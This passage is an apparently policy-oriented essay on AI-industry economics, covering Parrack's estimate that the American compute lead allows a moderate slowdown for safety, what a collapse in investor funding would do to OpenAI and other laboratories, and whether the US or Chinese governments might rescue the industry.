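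Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. On those figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed with about 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

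He makes a similar argument about using AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, 17 times as much. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack adds that racing has its own drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. Slowing down would also give American laboratories time to protect their models from spies. Without better security, he argues, a lead is worth little because China could steal much of it overnight.

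He considers several ways his argument could fail. China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or it might get around the export controls that limit its access to chips. The square-root relationship is also only an estimate, and the kind of research it describes is changing quickly. If AI researchers work well in parallel, a given cut in computing power would slow a laboratory more than he expects.

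Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it. He makes a good case that it is, at least for a moderate slowdown. But the American advantage in computing power exists because investors and profitable companies paid for it. A deliberate slowdown that did not reduce sales could preserve that advantage, while a collapse in investment would gradually erode it.

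### If the investors left

If investors stopped funding AI laboratories tomorrow but customers kept buying, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about 52 per cent to break even, not counting pay in shares. It would almost immediately cancel or delay new data centres, larger training runs and much of its hiring.

Development spending would probably fall by a larger share than total spending, because a company short of money has to keep serving the customers who provide it. If, for illustration, $8 billion of OpenAI's $20.9 billion in quarterly costs went on serving customers and could not be cut, the remaining $12.9 billion would have to fall to $2 billion, a cut of about 84 per cent. That would greatly slow work on the next frontier model. But $2 billion a quarter is far more than any university or charity spends on AI, and it would pay for a lot of research on smaller models.

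If customers also left, most of that research would stop. Google and Meta could fund it from advertising for a while, as Google did with AlphaGo, although their shareholders might object.

If AI laboratories went bankrupt, nobody could recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro or the other open models that people have already downloaded, and adapting such a model to a new purpose costs much less than training one from scratch. The bankrupt companies would also have to sell their chips, which might make computing power cheaper than ever for a few years. A university, an intelligence agency or a criminal group could then run experiments it can't afford now. A collapse could therefore slow progress at the frontier while helping people with small budgets catch up.

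That effect would fade as the chips wore out. In 2012 neural networks still had few customers, but AlexNet could run on cheap chips made for computer gamers. Today AI accounts for much of the spending on advanced chips, and demand from gamers could not replace it. A collapse would therefore also slow the fall in the cost of a given capability, so anyone with a small budget would have to wait longer to afford it. It might hold back dangerous capabilities more than earlier AI funding collapses did, but it would still only delay them.

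### Which governments could step in

Existing public programmes are too small to take over the industry. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over several years, mostly to subsidise chip factories. China's largest chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024, and a separate AI fund started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). OpenAI alone has costs of almost $84 billion a year at the latest rate.

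A government could fund one laboratory instead of the whole industry, and leave out the services for 100 million paying users. OpenAI's adjusted loss is about $44 billion a year at the latest rate, less than the $53.6 billion the Pentagon requested for its drone programme in a single budget. The United States could afford such a laboratory if its leaders wanted it enough, and China probably could too. For most other countries it would be a very heavy burden.

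Fear of a rival would be one motive for a rescue, as it was for building the hydrogen bomb, and the state of the economy might be another. Dayen describes AI investment as the only thing propping up the American economy, which would give politicians a strong reason to rescue the companies. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that an AI company could become too big to fail. But the economist Justin Wolfers estimates in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026) that all the investment in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, so the country could afford to lose it. Yglesias points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the people and materials now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. If politicians believed them, a rescue would be less likely.

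China's main difficulty is getting advanced chips, and more money would only partly solve it. Investors there are still willing to fund AI. The Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised $5 billion on the same weekend that the American companies called for a slowdown. A collapse in the United States could make chips easier for China to get, because Nvidia would lose many of its largest customers and have a strong reason to ask the American government to let it sell to Chinese ones.
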